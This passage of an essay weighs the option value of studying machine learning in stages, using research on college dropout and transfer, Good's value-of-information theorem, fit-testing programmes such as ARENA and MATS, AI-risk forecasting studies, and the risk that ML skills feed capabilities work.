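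*Stepping stone and option value in a model of postsecondary education* (Trachter, 2015) studies American two-year colleges, which are closer to a first course in ML. They are cheaper and easier than four-year colleges, and students who do well can transfer and take some of their credits with them. Of the students in the high-school class of 1972 who started at an academic two-year college, 5% left with its degree, 32% transferred to a four-year college, and 59% dropped out.

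Students in Trachter's model are unsure only of their own ability, which is either high or low and is gradually revealed by exams. Pessimists go straight to work, optimists start at a four-year college, and people in between start at a two-year college. Trachter calibrated the model to the class of 1972, then removed the options to transfer and drop out to measure how much of the return to college they accounted for. For two-year colleges, the option to transfer accounted for 69% of the average return and the option to drop out for the other 31%, so nobody would have enrolled without them. For four-year colleges, the option to drop out accounted for 87%.

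Trachter's 87% and Stange's 14% measure different things. Stange compares against students who commit to the best plan available, which may be not to enrol, and divides by the value of the whole opportunity. Trachter divides by the return to enrolling, and attributes to human capital only what a student would gain by staying until graduation. In the illustration above, the right to stop was worth 23 or 40 depending on the comparison. Both studies suggest that the right to stop matters a lot to people who are unsure of their ability, but neither percentage can be applied to studying ML.

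Trachter also found that two-year colleges added little, because without them many of their students would have started at a four-year college and left if it went badly. People can quit doctorates too, but taking a small ML course first probably saves far more than starting at a two-year college did. Four-year colleges cost only about twice as much as two-year ones, whereas a doctorate takes thousands of hours and a first course takes a few tens.

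Risk aversion also mattered. Trachter estimates that if students had been indifferent to risk, enrolment would have fallen from nearly 16% to 10% at two-year colleges and risen from 27% to nearly 50% at four-year colleges. Someone with limited savings who is protecting their own livelihood has the same reason to prefer a small first step. Someone who only wants to maximise their expected effect on the world has less reason to be cautious, though they still benefit from not wasting time.

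Students can limit their losses after graduating as well as by leaving early. *The Option Value of Human Capital* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2013) models students who are uncertain about how much a degree will raise their wages. They can drop out once they know more, and if they graduate and the degree turns out to be worth little, they can still take a job that doesn't require one. With both options, greater risk may lead more people to enrol, even if they dislike risk. An ML graduate who can't find ML work could similarly go back to ordinary programming. That only protects their livelihood if programming jobs still exist, and there may not be many in a future where AI has made ML engineers unnecessary.

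### The option to wait

Although being able to leave encourages people to start studying, being able to start later encourages them to wait. *Real options and human capital investment* (Jacobs, 2007) models this second effect. A person can enrol now, or work for a year and then decide. Studying costs I, which they can't recover. At first, the education returns R a year. After a year, that return either rises by a fraction u, with probability q, or falls by a fraction d, with probability 1 − q, and then stays the same forever. The interest rate is r.

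Someone who waits gives up a year's return, but can enrol only if the news is good. Ignoring taxes, which Jacobs includes, it makes sense to enrol at once only if

R > [rI / (1 + r)] × [(1 + r − q) / (r + (1 − q)(1 − d))].

Suppose I is 100, r is 5%, q is one half, and both u and d are 50%. A person who couldn't wait should enrol if the return is above 4.8 a year. A person who can wait should enrol at once only if it is above 8.7. Between 3.2 and 8.7, they should wait, and then enrol if the return rises. So it can be worth delaying an education even when its expected return is well above its cost.

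The condition doesn't contain u, the size of the possible rise, because people who enrol at once also benefit from good news. Waiting helps only by avoiding the bad outcome. Economists call this the "bad news principle". If the return could fall by 80% instead of 50%, the threshold in the illustration would double to 17.5. Someone who wants to wait before learning ML should therefore be able to name the bad news they might receive. If nothing they could plausibly hear in the next year would put them off, they gain nothing by waiting.

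Jacobs developed the model to explain why higher education pays so much better than safe investments. If people can wait, they need to expect a high return before they will enrol now. He points out that doubling tuition reduces enrolment by only about 5 to 10 percentage points, and that returns to education tend to be higher in countries with more unequal incomes. Both facts fit the model but could have other explanations, and he does not estimate what waiting is worth to any actual student. The vast majority of high-school graduates who go on to higher education don't wait. Jacobs replies that the return may be high enough to make waiting unattractive. That is possible, but students' behaviour still gives the model little direct support.

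Other economists reached the opposite conclusion by treating a different step as irreversible. In a model by Vincent Hogan and Ian Walker, students can leave education at any time but can never come back, so more risk in the labour market leads them to stay longer. Bilkic, Gries and Pilichowski (2009), in *Stay at school or start working?*, added the costs of schooling and also found that riskier incomes lengthen education. Jacobs objected to Hogan and Walker's model because people can return to education later, and because the result depends on students getting some enjoyment from studying. Bilkic and her co-authors' result doesn't depend on enjoyment, because each extra year of education in their model raises starting pay, but they still assume that nobody returns.

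Jacobs seems right about returning to education. In Stange's sample, between 16% and 29% of the men who went to work were back in education a year later, depending on when they had started working. Jacobs's own assumption suits some kinds of ML study better than others. Nobody can recover the hours they put into a course, but a person who studies in the evenings still has their job if they give up. Quitting a job to study full-time, as Critch advises, is much harder to reverse, and so is moving to another country for a doctorate.

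### News from the world and news from trying

These results are compatible because they depend on how the person would learn more. In Jacobs's main model, the news arrives after a year whether or not they enrol. In Stange's and Trachter's models, students find out how good they are by studying. Jacobs notes in his conclusion that if doubts about cost, including doubts about one's own abilities, shrink only as a person proceeds, it may be right to start at once even when the whole project has a negative expected value. In the staged illustration, for example, the full plan is worth −17 but starting it is worth 23.

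This does not fit well with his remark that his model suits uncertainty about ability better than uncertainty about the labour market. His reason is that people are unlikely to learn everything about the labour market within a year. But a person may not learn much from a year in some other job about whether they would do well at university. He also says that the main results still hold if the uncertainty never fully disappears, so the model may suit uncertainty about the labour market better than he suggests, even if people learn about it slowly.

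The staged illustration can show how much waiting is worth. Suppose that everything the first course would reveal will become public within a year anyway. A person who waits then pays for the first course only in the good case, and can expect

0.3 × (150 − 50) = 30,

which is 7 more than the 23 from starting now. The 7 is the cost of the first course in the seven cases out of ten where it leads nowhere, and it is the most that waiting could save. A year's delay also multiplies the value by e^(−h), where h is the yearly hazard rate of transformative AI. Waiting therefore wins only if h is below about 0.27. On Ord's or Erdil's forecast, the person should wait for the news, and on Kokotajlo's or Christiano's they should take the course now.

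If a person can get the news only by trying, waiting a year leaves them with the same choice and less time. Waiting is then worth 23 × e^(−h), which is less than 23 under any forecast.

Let s be the chance that real news settles the question within a year, and suppose that otherwise the person takes the course at the end of the year. Waiting is then worth (23 + 7s) × e^(−h). At h = 0.1, waiting beats starting now only if s is above 35%. On Ord's forecast, an s of 15% is enough.

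The cost of the first step matters even more. If it were 25 instead of 10, starting now would be worth only 8, while waiting for news that was certain to come would be worth 25.5 before allowing for the delay. Waiting would then be better even on Christiano's forecast, the fastest of the four. This is a reason to start a short course without much deliberation, but to consider what news might arrive next year before giving up a job.

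In Jacobs's model, education normally pays off forever. If transformative AI would end that return, the hazard rate of its arrival acts much like an addition to the interest rate. The table repeats the earlier example, in which study costs 100, with two made-up hazard rates.

| Hazard rate per year | Yearly return needed if waiting is impossible | Yearly return needed to start at once if waiting is possible |
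|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | 22.2 |
| 0.3 | 29.4 | 40.5 |

The possibility of waiting raises the required return by 83% without a deadline, but by only 37% at a hazard rate of 0.3. A short deadline therefore weakens the case for waiting, but it weakens the case for studying at all much more, because the return has to be about six times as high to cover the cost in the time available.

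### Which doubts about ML go away by waiting

Waiting would have done little to settle the software engineer's doubts about their ability and whether they would enjoy the work. Trying is also the main way people find out how fast they learn.

Stange's estimates give some idea of how much trying can reveal. After one year of college, a student's grades so far counted for about half of the best prediction of next year's grades, and high-school grades, test scores and other background counted for the other half. By the fourth year, college grades counted for about four fifths. If ML is similar, a person's past record is a useful but rather incomplete guide to how well they will do.

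Other doubts are about the world, and the person will learn more about them whether or not they study. These include when transformative AI will come, whether companies will still want to hire people with ML skills, and how many other people are learning the same things. The Amsterdam student's question about the relative value of engineers and researchers is mostly of this kind.

Published timeline forecasts have changed direction twice since 2023, so someone who decided then to wait for them to settle would still be waiting. Ord's distribution is so broad that one uneventful year would hardly narrow it. For timelines alone, the chance s of settling the question within a year is probably well below the 35% needed to justify waiting at h = 0.1.

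News about a deadline can also come too late. In Jacobs's model, a person who waits for good news loses one year's return and then carries on as planned. With transformative AI, the clearest evidence that time was short might be its arrival. Someone who had waited to avoid wasting money on a degree would then be glad they had, but someone who wanted to help make the transition safer would have missed their chance. News about hiring is more useful to both, since it probably arrives more gradually and people can still act on it.

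Some doubts belong to both groups. Whether a person's ML skills would help or do harm depends partly on what AI companies and governments do, which anyone can follow in the news. It also depends on whether that person can tell safety work from capabilities work, and they may need to learn some ML first. Knowing how developers train and test models can also help a reader get more out of evidence about timelines, such as a METR report, so a basic course may make later waiting more useful.

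A person can also combine the two approaches by taking a cheap course now and holding off on anything expensive. Jacobs mentions such "compound options" as a subject for future research. For example, someone considering a doctorate could learn the basics in the months before the next round of applications, then decide with a better idea of their own ability and the state of the field. The course would add little delay, because they would have to wait for that round anyway.

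People can also try something out at work. Stange points out that if people learn as much about themselves at work as at college, and can switch between the two equally easily, then the information they would gain from college gives them no net reason to enrol. His estimates leave out most of what people learn at work, so they may overstate how much the search for information leads people into college. A programmer whose job already involves adapting and testing models may learn nearly as much from the job as from a course. An accountant or a civil servant probably wouldn't, and has more to gain from trying ML separately.

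### Why students at college are an imperfect guide

All these studies assume that the labour market stays much the same. In Jacobs's model, the return stays fixed after the first year. Trachter gives each worker a constant wage that depends on ability and education. Stange assumes that students predict their incomes by looking at similar people twelve years older, whose real incomes he holds constant from age 38 to 62. A student who did the same today would use people who learned ML in about 2014 to predict their own earnings in 2038, which is Ord's median date for transformative AI.

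An unstable labour market could push the value of a first course either way. More uncertainty normally makes an option more valuable, as it does in Stange's model, provided that people get the news before they have to pay for the next stage. But a stage that takes years may finish after the skill has lost its value. The staged illustration has so far ignored the time that further study takes. If the skill is worth 150 only when the person finishes before transformative AI arrives, and they pay the 40 in any case, the first course is worth taking only if

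0.3 × (150 × e^(−hT) − 40) > 10,

where T is the length of the further study in years. At h = 0.1, this holds for anything up to about seven years, which covers an ordinary doctorate. At h = 0.3, it holds only up to about 2.4 years. On the faster forecasts, then, a first course can be a good way into a few months of practical training and a poor way into a PhD, even for someone who turns out to be very good at ML.

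College students also face no outcome like the −60 in the illustration. In Trachter's model, a graduate always earns more than someone without a degree, even if their ability turns out to be low, so at worst college isn't worth the cost. The estimates also cover only the benefits to the students themselves. A person learning ML to protect their livelihood is in a fairly similar position, apart from the unstable labour market. A person who wants to do good could end up in a well-paid job that makes the world more dangerous, and their grades and wages would give them no reason to stop.

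## What studying reveals before a larger commitment

Real courses are less reliable than the first course in the illustration of studying in stages, which showed for certain whether the finished skill would help, do harm or make no difference. People also don't always respond sensibly to what they learn. Either problem can make a course not worth taking.

### Why free evidence should help

The value of information has an exact formula. Suppose a person has to choose an action a, and can first make an observation whose possible results are e₁, e₂ and so on. Then

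value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxₐ E[U(a) | eₖ] − maxₐ E[U(a)].

U(a) is the value of action a, E[U(a) | eₖ] is its expected value given the result eₖ, and maxₐ means taking the highest value over all actions. The sum is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, and the last term is the expected value of choosing straight away.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this difference can't be negative for an ideal agent when looking is free. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the proof with American taxes. If each state adopts the tax regime that gives its residents the highest income, national income must be at least as high as under any single national regime. Similarly, someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result, and at worst they pick the same one every time. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) describes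 two earlier versions of the idea, a similar proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a forerunner that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931.

Evidence has value for a decision only if some possible result would change the best choice. If someone would start a doctorate however their first ML course went, the course has no value to them as information, though they may still learn something useful.

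The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value, and that their new probability for anything is their old probability for it given what they have just learned. It also assumes that gathering evidence takes no money or time, closes off no opportunities, and doesn't affect the events that decide whether an action succeeds. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain, so a vague impression of one's own ability can be useful too.

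Taking an ML course breaks several of these conditions. The course takes time, and transformative AI may arrive before it ends. It also makes the student better at ML, so it partly creates the fit it is supposed to reveal, which is usually welcome. It may also change what the student wants. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but would lose interest in the novel on learning who the villain was. That person is better off choosing without knowing. A reader replied that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. Either way, an accountant who discovers how interesting ML is may find accountancy duller afterwards, which leaves them worse off if they stay in it.

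Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample. A person glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can judge its position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so they will think the position is probably even, and they will make the opposite mistake whenever it is even. If they can then pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if it wins, they will pick the losing side every time. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this. Even if it does, the problem probably matters little for a prospective ML student, because it arises only when both neighbouring positions have the opposite answer to the true one. A glance would always make the right answer more likely if the question were which half of the clock face the hand was in, and "am I suited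 to this work?" seems much more like that question.

Ordinary human failings are a bigger worry. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that more information can leave people worse off if they take signals at face value, forget things, cling to old beliefs or engage in wishful thinking.

### A course that sometimes misleads

Take the staged illustration again, with costs of 10 and 40 and a skill worth 150, 0 or −60 (probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2). Suppose now that the first course gives either an encouraging or a discouraging result, which is right with probability q. A right result encourages the people for whom the skill would be worth 150 and discourages everyone else. Someone who goes on only after an encouraging result can expect

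0.3 × q × 110 − (1 − q) × (0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 100) − 10 = 73q − 50.

With a perfect course this is 23, as before. At q = 0.8 it falls to 8.4, and the plan breaks even at about q = 0.68. The size of the possible harm, which made no difference with a perfect course, matters again because some people will go on when they shouldn't.

| Chance that the course is right | Value of the plan | Value if the harm is −600 instead of −60 |
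|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −6.2 | −49.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | −31.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | −13.2 |
| 0.9 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 23 | 23 |

These figures are consistent with the theorem. At q = 0.5 the result is pure noise, so an ideal agent would ignore it and stop, losing only the 10 they paid for the course. A person who trusted the result would lose 13.5 on average. Even if the course were free, they would be 3.5 worse off on average than if they had never taken it.

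### Cheap tests of personal fit

People have suggested many ways to find out whether they would be good at ML without studying it for years. The quickest is in an appendix to *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022). EAs are members of the effective altruism movement. Aaron Scher, who wrote the appendix and called his opinion highly non-expert, proposed spending at least six hours on an open problem about how to get an AI to report what it really knows. If those are among the worst six hours of someone's week, technical safety research may not suit them. If the hours are fairly enjoyable, he suggested learning the basics of the field, which he thought takes 20 to 150 hours, and then spending about eight hours or more summarising research for others.

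Six hours is probably enough to notice strong dislike, but not to measure ability. The problem is quite theoretical, while much of the paid work is writing code and running experiments. Scher acknowledged that some people are put off by this problem and then find other parts of the field very interesting.

A test can also fit around a job. In *If I want to test how good I would be*, a 26-year-old ML engineer planned to read about the topics that interested them most, comment on other people's posts and write some of their own. They would study a subject such as differential equations only if they kept getting stuck without it. The engineer sensibly wanted feedback before making a large investment, but also asked how they would know if they weren't a good fit. Online feedback is an unreliable guide to fit, because readers may ignore a good post if they have never heard of its author.

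Weekend hackathons are another low-commitment option, and short programmes require more. ARENA, which teaches ML for AI safety in London, lasts five weeks. MATS, a research fellowship with experienced mentors, lasts twelve weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend for summer 2026. Both are cheap for participants compared with a doctorate, but someone else pays for them, and one reader of an ARENA report objected that five weeks with all expenses paid isn't a particularly low-cost way to discover that AI safety isn't for you.

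80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* recommends making a first guess at the best role, doing small tests, trying something for 3 to 12 months and then re-evaluating. Its advice for people with some work experience is usually to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. Applying is an especially good test for someone who wants to protect their livelihood, because a job offer is what they need. Someone who wants to do good also has to ask whether the job is worth doing.

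A short test is worth using only if it is accurate enough. Suppose, in the illustration, that a weekend project subtracts 1 from the payoff and correctly sorts people with probability 0.7, and that only those who pass take the first course, with q = 0.8. The value of the plan rises from 8.4 to 10.9. If the project is right only 60% of the time, the value is 7.0, which is lower than without the project, because it turns away two in five of the people who would have done well. At that accuracy, even people who have already done the project would do better to ignore the result.

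tlevin argued that people should first test themselves at whatever would be most valuable if they turned out to excel at it, because some careers do vastly more good than others and people can't easily know whether they would be very good at something until they try it. They should move on to the next most valuable option only when they have good evidence of poor fit, such as a bad experience with a long research project, and not just because they think of themselves as a "people person".

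In 2022 tlevin ranked technical safety research first. By May 2023 tlevin thought most people early in their careers should try AI governance instead, because it seemed more tractable than before and alignment research seemed less so. The reasoning about testing still held, but anyone who had followed the original advice would have spent months testing their fit for what tlevin now thought was the wrong job.

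Exploring also takes time, and tlevin thought that delaying a policy career by a year reduces a person's lifetime impact by 10–20%. Todd replied that this was too high. He assumed a 5% yearly chance of AI and productivity that grows by 30% a year up to a hundredfold, and estimated a loss of 6.6%. On that estimate, a year of exploring is worthwhile if it leads to a path about 7% better. That seems easy to achieve for a person with several very different options, and a few weekends of exploring should be easy to justify.

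### Do early results predict later success?

ARENA asked participants before and after the course how confident they were that AI safety was the right field for them. In the May–June 2026 cohort, the average rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Eighteen of the 26 who finished said their career goals had shifted at least partly. ARENA takes this as a sign that the programme works as a test of fit.

A rise in average confidence doesn't show that the course can tell suitable people from unsuitable ones. If people's expectations are reasonable to begin with, a good test should encourage some and discourage others, leaving the average roughly unchanged. The average also rose in the previous cohort, by 0.4. Participants may have started out too pessimistic, the training may have improved their fit, or five weeks among enthusiasts may have made them overconfident. The 26 don't include one person who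 left partway through, who may have learned more about their fit than anyone else.

The job outcomes are similarly hard to interpret. At the end of the course, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had their offers before it began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of the course. Only one participant wasn't planning to work in AI safety, and that person was going into a neighbouring field. ARENA had picked the 27 participants from 571 applicants, partly for how likely they were to pursue AI safety, and eight were already working or on fellowships in the field, so few were likely to have given up on it by the end.

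In a recruiting post, MATS says that about 80% of the 446 fellows it has had over four years now work directly in AI safety or security. This is encouraging for people who get in, but it can't show how much MATS contributed. In an earlier MATS survey of alumni, 10% thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that the sample is heavily skewed towards successful alumni. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most, which is true only if one adds the last three answers together. Some of the employment figures are hard to believe. For one recent cohort, 94% of respondents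 are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. The categories must at least overlap, so relying on these figures would be unwise.

The evidence that a beginner's early performance predicts later success is weak. MATS (2026) reviewed how it chooses fellows after about 2,200 people applied for its summer cohort. Applicants' coding-test scores modestly predicted which of them mentors wanted, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. But in an earlier cohort, the same test did not predict how highly mentors rated people's performance once they were working together. A measure of research taste improved the predictions a little, though possibly by chance. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the analysts expected only weak predictions because publishing also depends on a fellow's mentor,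 project and later opportunities.

In a larger study of the same kind in medicine, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues used data on 4,659 alumni of American programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers. Applicants' grades and test scores did not predict whether they ended up in research-oriented workplaces or how much of their effort went into research. In a smaller dataset from two universities, even the papers they had published during their PhDs did not predict where they would work.

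These studies probably understate how well early tests predict success, because they cover only people whom a demanding programme had already admitted, nearly all of them with strong records. Similarly, height predicts who becomes a professional basketball player much better than it predicts success among professionals. Complete beginners vary much more in ability, and a beginner doesn't yet know where they fall in that range. They might learn a good deal from finding out that they can't follow an introductory course, or that they can finish it in half the usual time. A moderately good result seems to predict much less.

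A rejection is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fellowship accepts 20% of applicants who would eventually succeed in the field and 2% of those who wouldn't. A person who thinks they have a 30% chance of succeeding should raise that estimate to 81% if they get in, but lower it only to 26% if they don't. A person can also be well suited to the work and still not find a job. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and reports that hiring is extremely selective and that AI automation is raising the bar for human contributions.

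### Understanding the technology

Some people want to study ML so they can judge claims about AI for themselves. tlevin thought this would be valuable for anyone working on AI policy or recruiting people to the field. Someone who knows the technical material can form their own view of when different abilities might appear, and can better tell useful safety research from research that only looks useful. Without that knowledge, they have to choose which experts to trust with little basis for choosing. Critch made a broader version of this argument, fearing that people who lacked such knowledge might end up completely lost.

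tlevin originally suggested studying ML for a few months, then spending a few hours a week staying up to date. A commenter objected that months of self-study could be a net negative for people going into policy, because it would take time they needed for policy skills. tlevin agreed that for applied policy work, the best use of a person's time is very unlikely to include months of technical training.

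A basic understanding takes much less time than that. One guide to ML careers has a 12-hour introduction for people who know some coding, calculus and linear algebra, with five hours for building intuition, three for backpropagation (how a neural network learns from its errors) and four for the kind of network behind today's chatbots. ARENA's participants estimated that its week on neural-network fundamentals would have taken them 2.6 weeks alone, or about 100 hours of full-time study. They thought the week on evaluations, which teaches people to design tests of what AI models can and will do, would have taken 1.3 weeks, or about 50 hours. Studying evaluations may be the best use of time for someone who mainly wants to assess claims about AI, because so many of those claims are based on them. But most people will need longer than ARENA's participants, who could already program well.

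Knowing ML helps a person judge some claims about risk far more than others. Someone who has built an evaluation can more easily see why METR's benchmark and the internal company data that Naam describes could differ so much on how long a task AI can complete. That experience won't help them predict whether governments would enforce a pause or whether a company would delay a profitable model. Expertise doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is either, since the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagreed widely about it.

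The first few dozen hours of study are probably much more useful than the next few hundred for deciding whether to make a larger commitment. They are enough to correct basic misunderstandings, such as the idea that programmers write a chatbot's answers in advance. After that, a person is mostly learning to do machine learning work.

### Timelines and outcomes

If technical expertise made people much better at predicting AI, a prospective student could study to find out how long they had left. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who usually know less about the subject, exchanged arguments and made forecasts over several months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

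Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters, but the experts did better on AI. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% probability to this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters had given 2.3%.

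The experts' advantage is real but hard to generalise from. All four benchmarks rose faster than expected, so they provide little more evidence than one would, and anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well. Even the experts were badly surprised, though they knew far more than a person does after a first course. Todd's comparison of forecasts also suggests that expertise helps, but the company leaders who came closest in it see unreleased models and spending plans, which studying doesn't give access to.

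Expertise makes even less difference to long-range dates. The two groups' median dates for AGI in the institute's latest survey were only three years apart. Good short-term forecasts also don't show who is right about the risk, because the institute found no clear relationship in the tournament between people's accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intensive discussion that the institute held next. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical read, argued and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds.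 They expected one of the best of these to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

The two groups were closer on the very long run. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute therefore seemed to be about how soon things could go badly wrong and how the world changes in general, and an ML course covers little of either.

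Participants in that study had weeks of contact with well-informed people who disagreed with them, which is more than most students get. If that hardly changed anyone's views, a course is unlikely to settle a student's view of how AI will turn out. But the participants already had firm opinions, so the views of someone undecided may change more. Studying would then be more informative for them, and whom they study with would matter more.

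### How study can mislead the learner

People who have put months into something are often reluctant to stop, even though they can't get those months back either way. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, and it attacks exactly the part of a staged plan that makes it worthwhile. Suppose that the first course is right 80% of the time, but that a person who gets a discouraging result goes on anyway with probability f. The plan is then worth

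8.4 − 25.4f.

Studying first becomes worse than not studying once the person ignores a third of discouraging results. If they ignore all of them (f = 1), the result is −17, the same as committing to everything at the start. A shorter first course probably requires less investment and makes discouraging results less tempting to ignore, since the person has less to write off.

New colleagues are a subtler influence. ARENA's participants work in an office full of people in AI safety, and they rated being there at 9.4 out of 10. One thought the most valuable gain was insight from talking to people, including a sense of what they considered important. Colleagues' opinions are useful information, but it is easy to count the same information several times. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and hearing a colleague endorse it should multiply the odds by 1.5. If five colleagues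 endorse it and the person treats their opinions as independent, they will put the chance at 76%. But if all five got the idea from the same essay, the right figure is about 39%.

A newcomer's colleagues are a selected group. People who studied AI risk and found the arguments weak mostly went into other work, so a newcomer to a safety organisation rarely meets them. An AI company may instead attract people who found the arguments weak, and employees who own shares have a reason to hope that fast progress will go well. Two students could take the same course, join different organisations and end up with opposite views, each convinced that their view came from technical knowledge. Such changes of view can also lead people into work they would once have thought harmful.

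tlevin observed that career decisions among high-achieving students are mostly social and emotional, and depend heavily on status and identity. This was meant to explain why so few people tried technical research, but it would apply equally to those who tried it, made friends and then couldn't bring themselves to leave.

People can partly protect themselves by deciding in advance what would make them stop. Ahmed and Salow argue that the sound advice behind I. J. Good's theorem is to make one's action depend on the answer to a question, and that looking for the answer before acting is rational only as a way of doing this. For an ML student, the question might be whether they can reproduce the main result of a simple paper within 40 hours, and whether they would willingly spend another 40 on the next one. It helps to write down beforehand what they will do in each case and give a copy to a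 friend who doesn't work in AI.

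## When the skill could do harm

A person who writes down when they will stop studying should also write down when they will refuse to use what they have learned. People can use ML skills in ways that make the world worse, sometimes in jobs that pay very well, so someone protecting their livelihood may judge the same job offer differently from someone trying to do good.

### How ML skills can make things worse

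Machine learning skills could do harm most directly through capabilities work. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train powerful models brings transformative AI closer, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours argues that the overwhelming majority of jobs at the companies building the most capable models have this effect. It includes even sales and fundraising, because they help the company succeed. In an August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data sped up AI progress most, and that fine-tuning and building applications sped it up less. That ranking is probably out of date, because companies now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after the main training run.

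Safety research can have the same effect if it makes systems more useful, as Christiano's work on human feedback did. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does. Suppose 1,000 people work full-time on AI safety, and one of them publishes a technique that brings transformative AI forward by one working day. Together they lose 1,000 working days, or about four years of one person's work. The technique is a net benefit only if it is worth more than that.

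People can also help a company that is racing its competitors just by joining it. Fortune (2024) reported that a prominent safety researcher had left OpenAI to do much the same job at Anthropic, and suggested that a reputation for safety could help companies recruit. If so, a safety researcher who joins a company may attract colleagues who then do capabilities work.

### The freedom not to use a skill

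Knowing how to train a model does no harm by itself, and one more person knowing what free online courses already teach adds almost nothing to the dangerous knowledge in the world. Knowledge is more dangerous when few people have it. For example, an unpublished way to make training ten times cheaper could leak through a conversation or a stolen laptop, even if its discoverer never used it. Beginners are a long way from knowing anything like that, so nearly all the harm they could do would come from using the skill.

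This suggests a simple argument for learning ML. A person with the skill can still do everything they could do before. If using it would do harm, they can leave it alone. Apart from the cost of study, then, its value can't be negative. If u is the expected effect of using the skill given what the person knows at the time, the skill is worth

E[max(0, u)],

which is never below zero. I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence relies on the same reasoning, and the two arguments fail in similar ways. This one assumes that people judge u correctly and act on their judgement. It also assumes that nobody treats them differently because they have the skill. But companies make tempting offers to people with ML skills, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risks.

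Suppose, as an illustration, that the skill is worth 150 with probability 0.3, nothing with probability 0.5, and −300 with probability 0.2, leaving aside the cost of study. Its owner always uses it in the good case, and uses it in the harmful case with probability d. Its value is then

0.3 × 150 − 0.2 × 300 × d = 45 − 60d,

which is negative when d is above 0.75. If the harm were only 60, as in the earlier illustrations, the skill would be worth at least 33 however its owner behaved. If it were 600, the threshold would fall to 0.375. The freedom not to use a skill matters most when the possible harm is large, and that is also when a person most needs to be sure they would exercise it.

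### Why people use a skill they should leave alone

Pay is the obvious reason someone might use the skill even when it could do harm. Fortune reported packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers in 2024. In the illustration, a person who doesn't know which case they are in should expect using the skill to be worth 45 − 60 = −15 to the world. If they value the salary and status at more than 15 on the same scale, they will use it every time, and d will be 1. Someone who studied ML only to protect their income might ignore the −15.

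Companies often pay partly in shares that employees receive only if they stay, which makes it harder to leave. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would take care to stay financially comfortable with leaving and with the shares losing value. A reader objected that someone in his role shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if they concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also cared about what he could do with the money, including donating it. His best guess was that he should accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

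People can walk away from such money. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone, had left Anthropic before his shares vested. But his departure doesn't show how many people with similar worries stayed.

Status can make a bad argument sound better. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that it is very convenient to conclude that the best way to help the world is to work at a famous, fast-growing company that pays a lot. He also warned that people become more like their colleagues, a problem that begins during study and probably gets worse over years in a job. One commenter on *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, an essay by a former cybersecurity worker, knew someone who disliked advertising, joined Google and gradually came to like advertising more. The person returned to their old opinion after leaving, and neither change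 came from a new argument.

People may also honestly mistake the harmful case for the good one. Suppose they have evidence that is right with probability q, and use the skill only when it looks favourable. The value is then

0.3 × 150 × q − 0.2 × 300 × (1 − q) = 105q − 60,

which is positive if q is above 57%. As with a misleading first course, the danger is in trusting weak evidence too much. Someone whose judgement is right half the time but who acts on it anyway will lose 7.5 on average.

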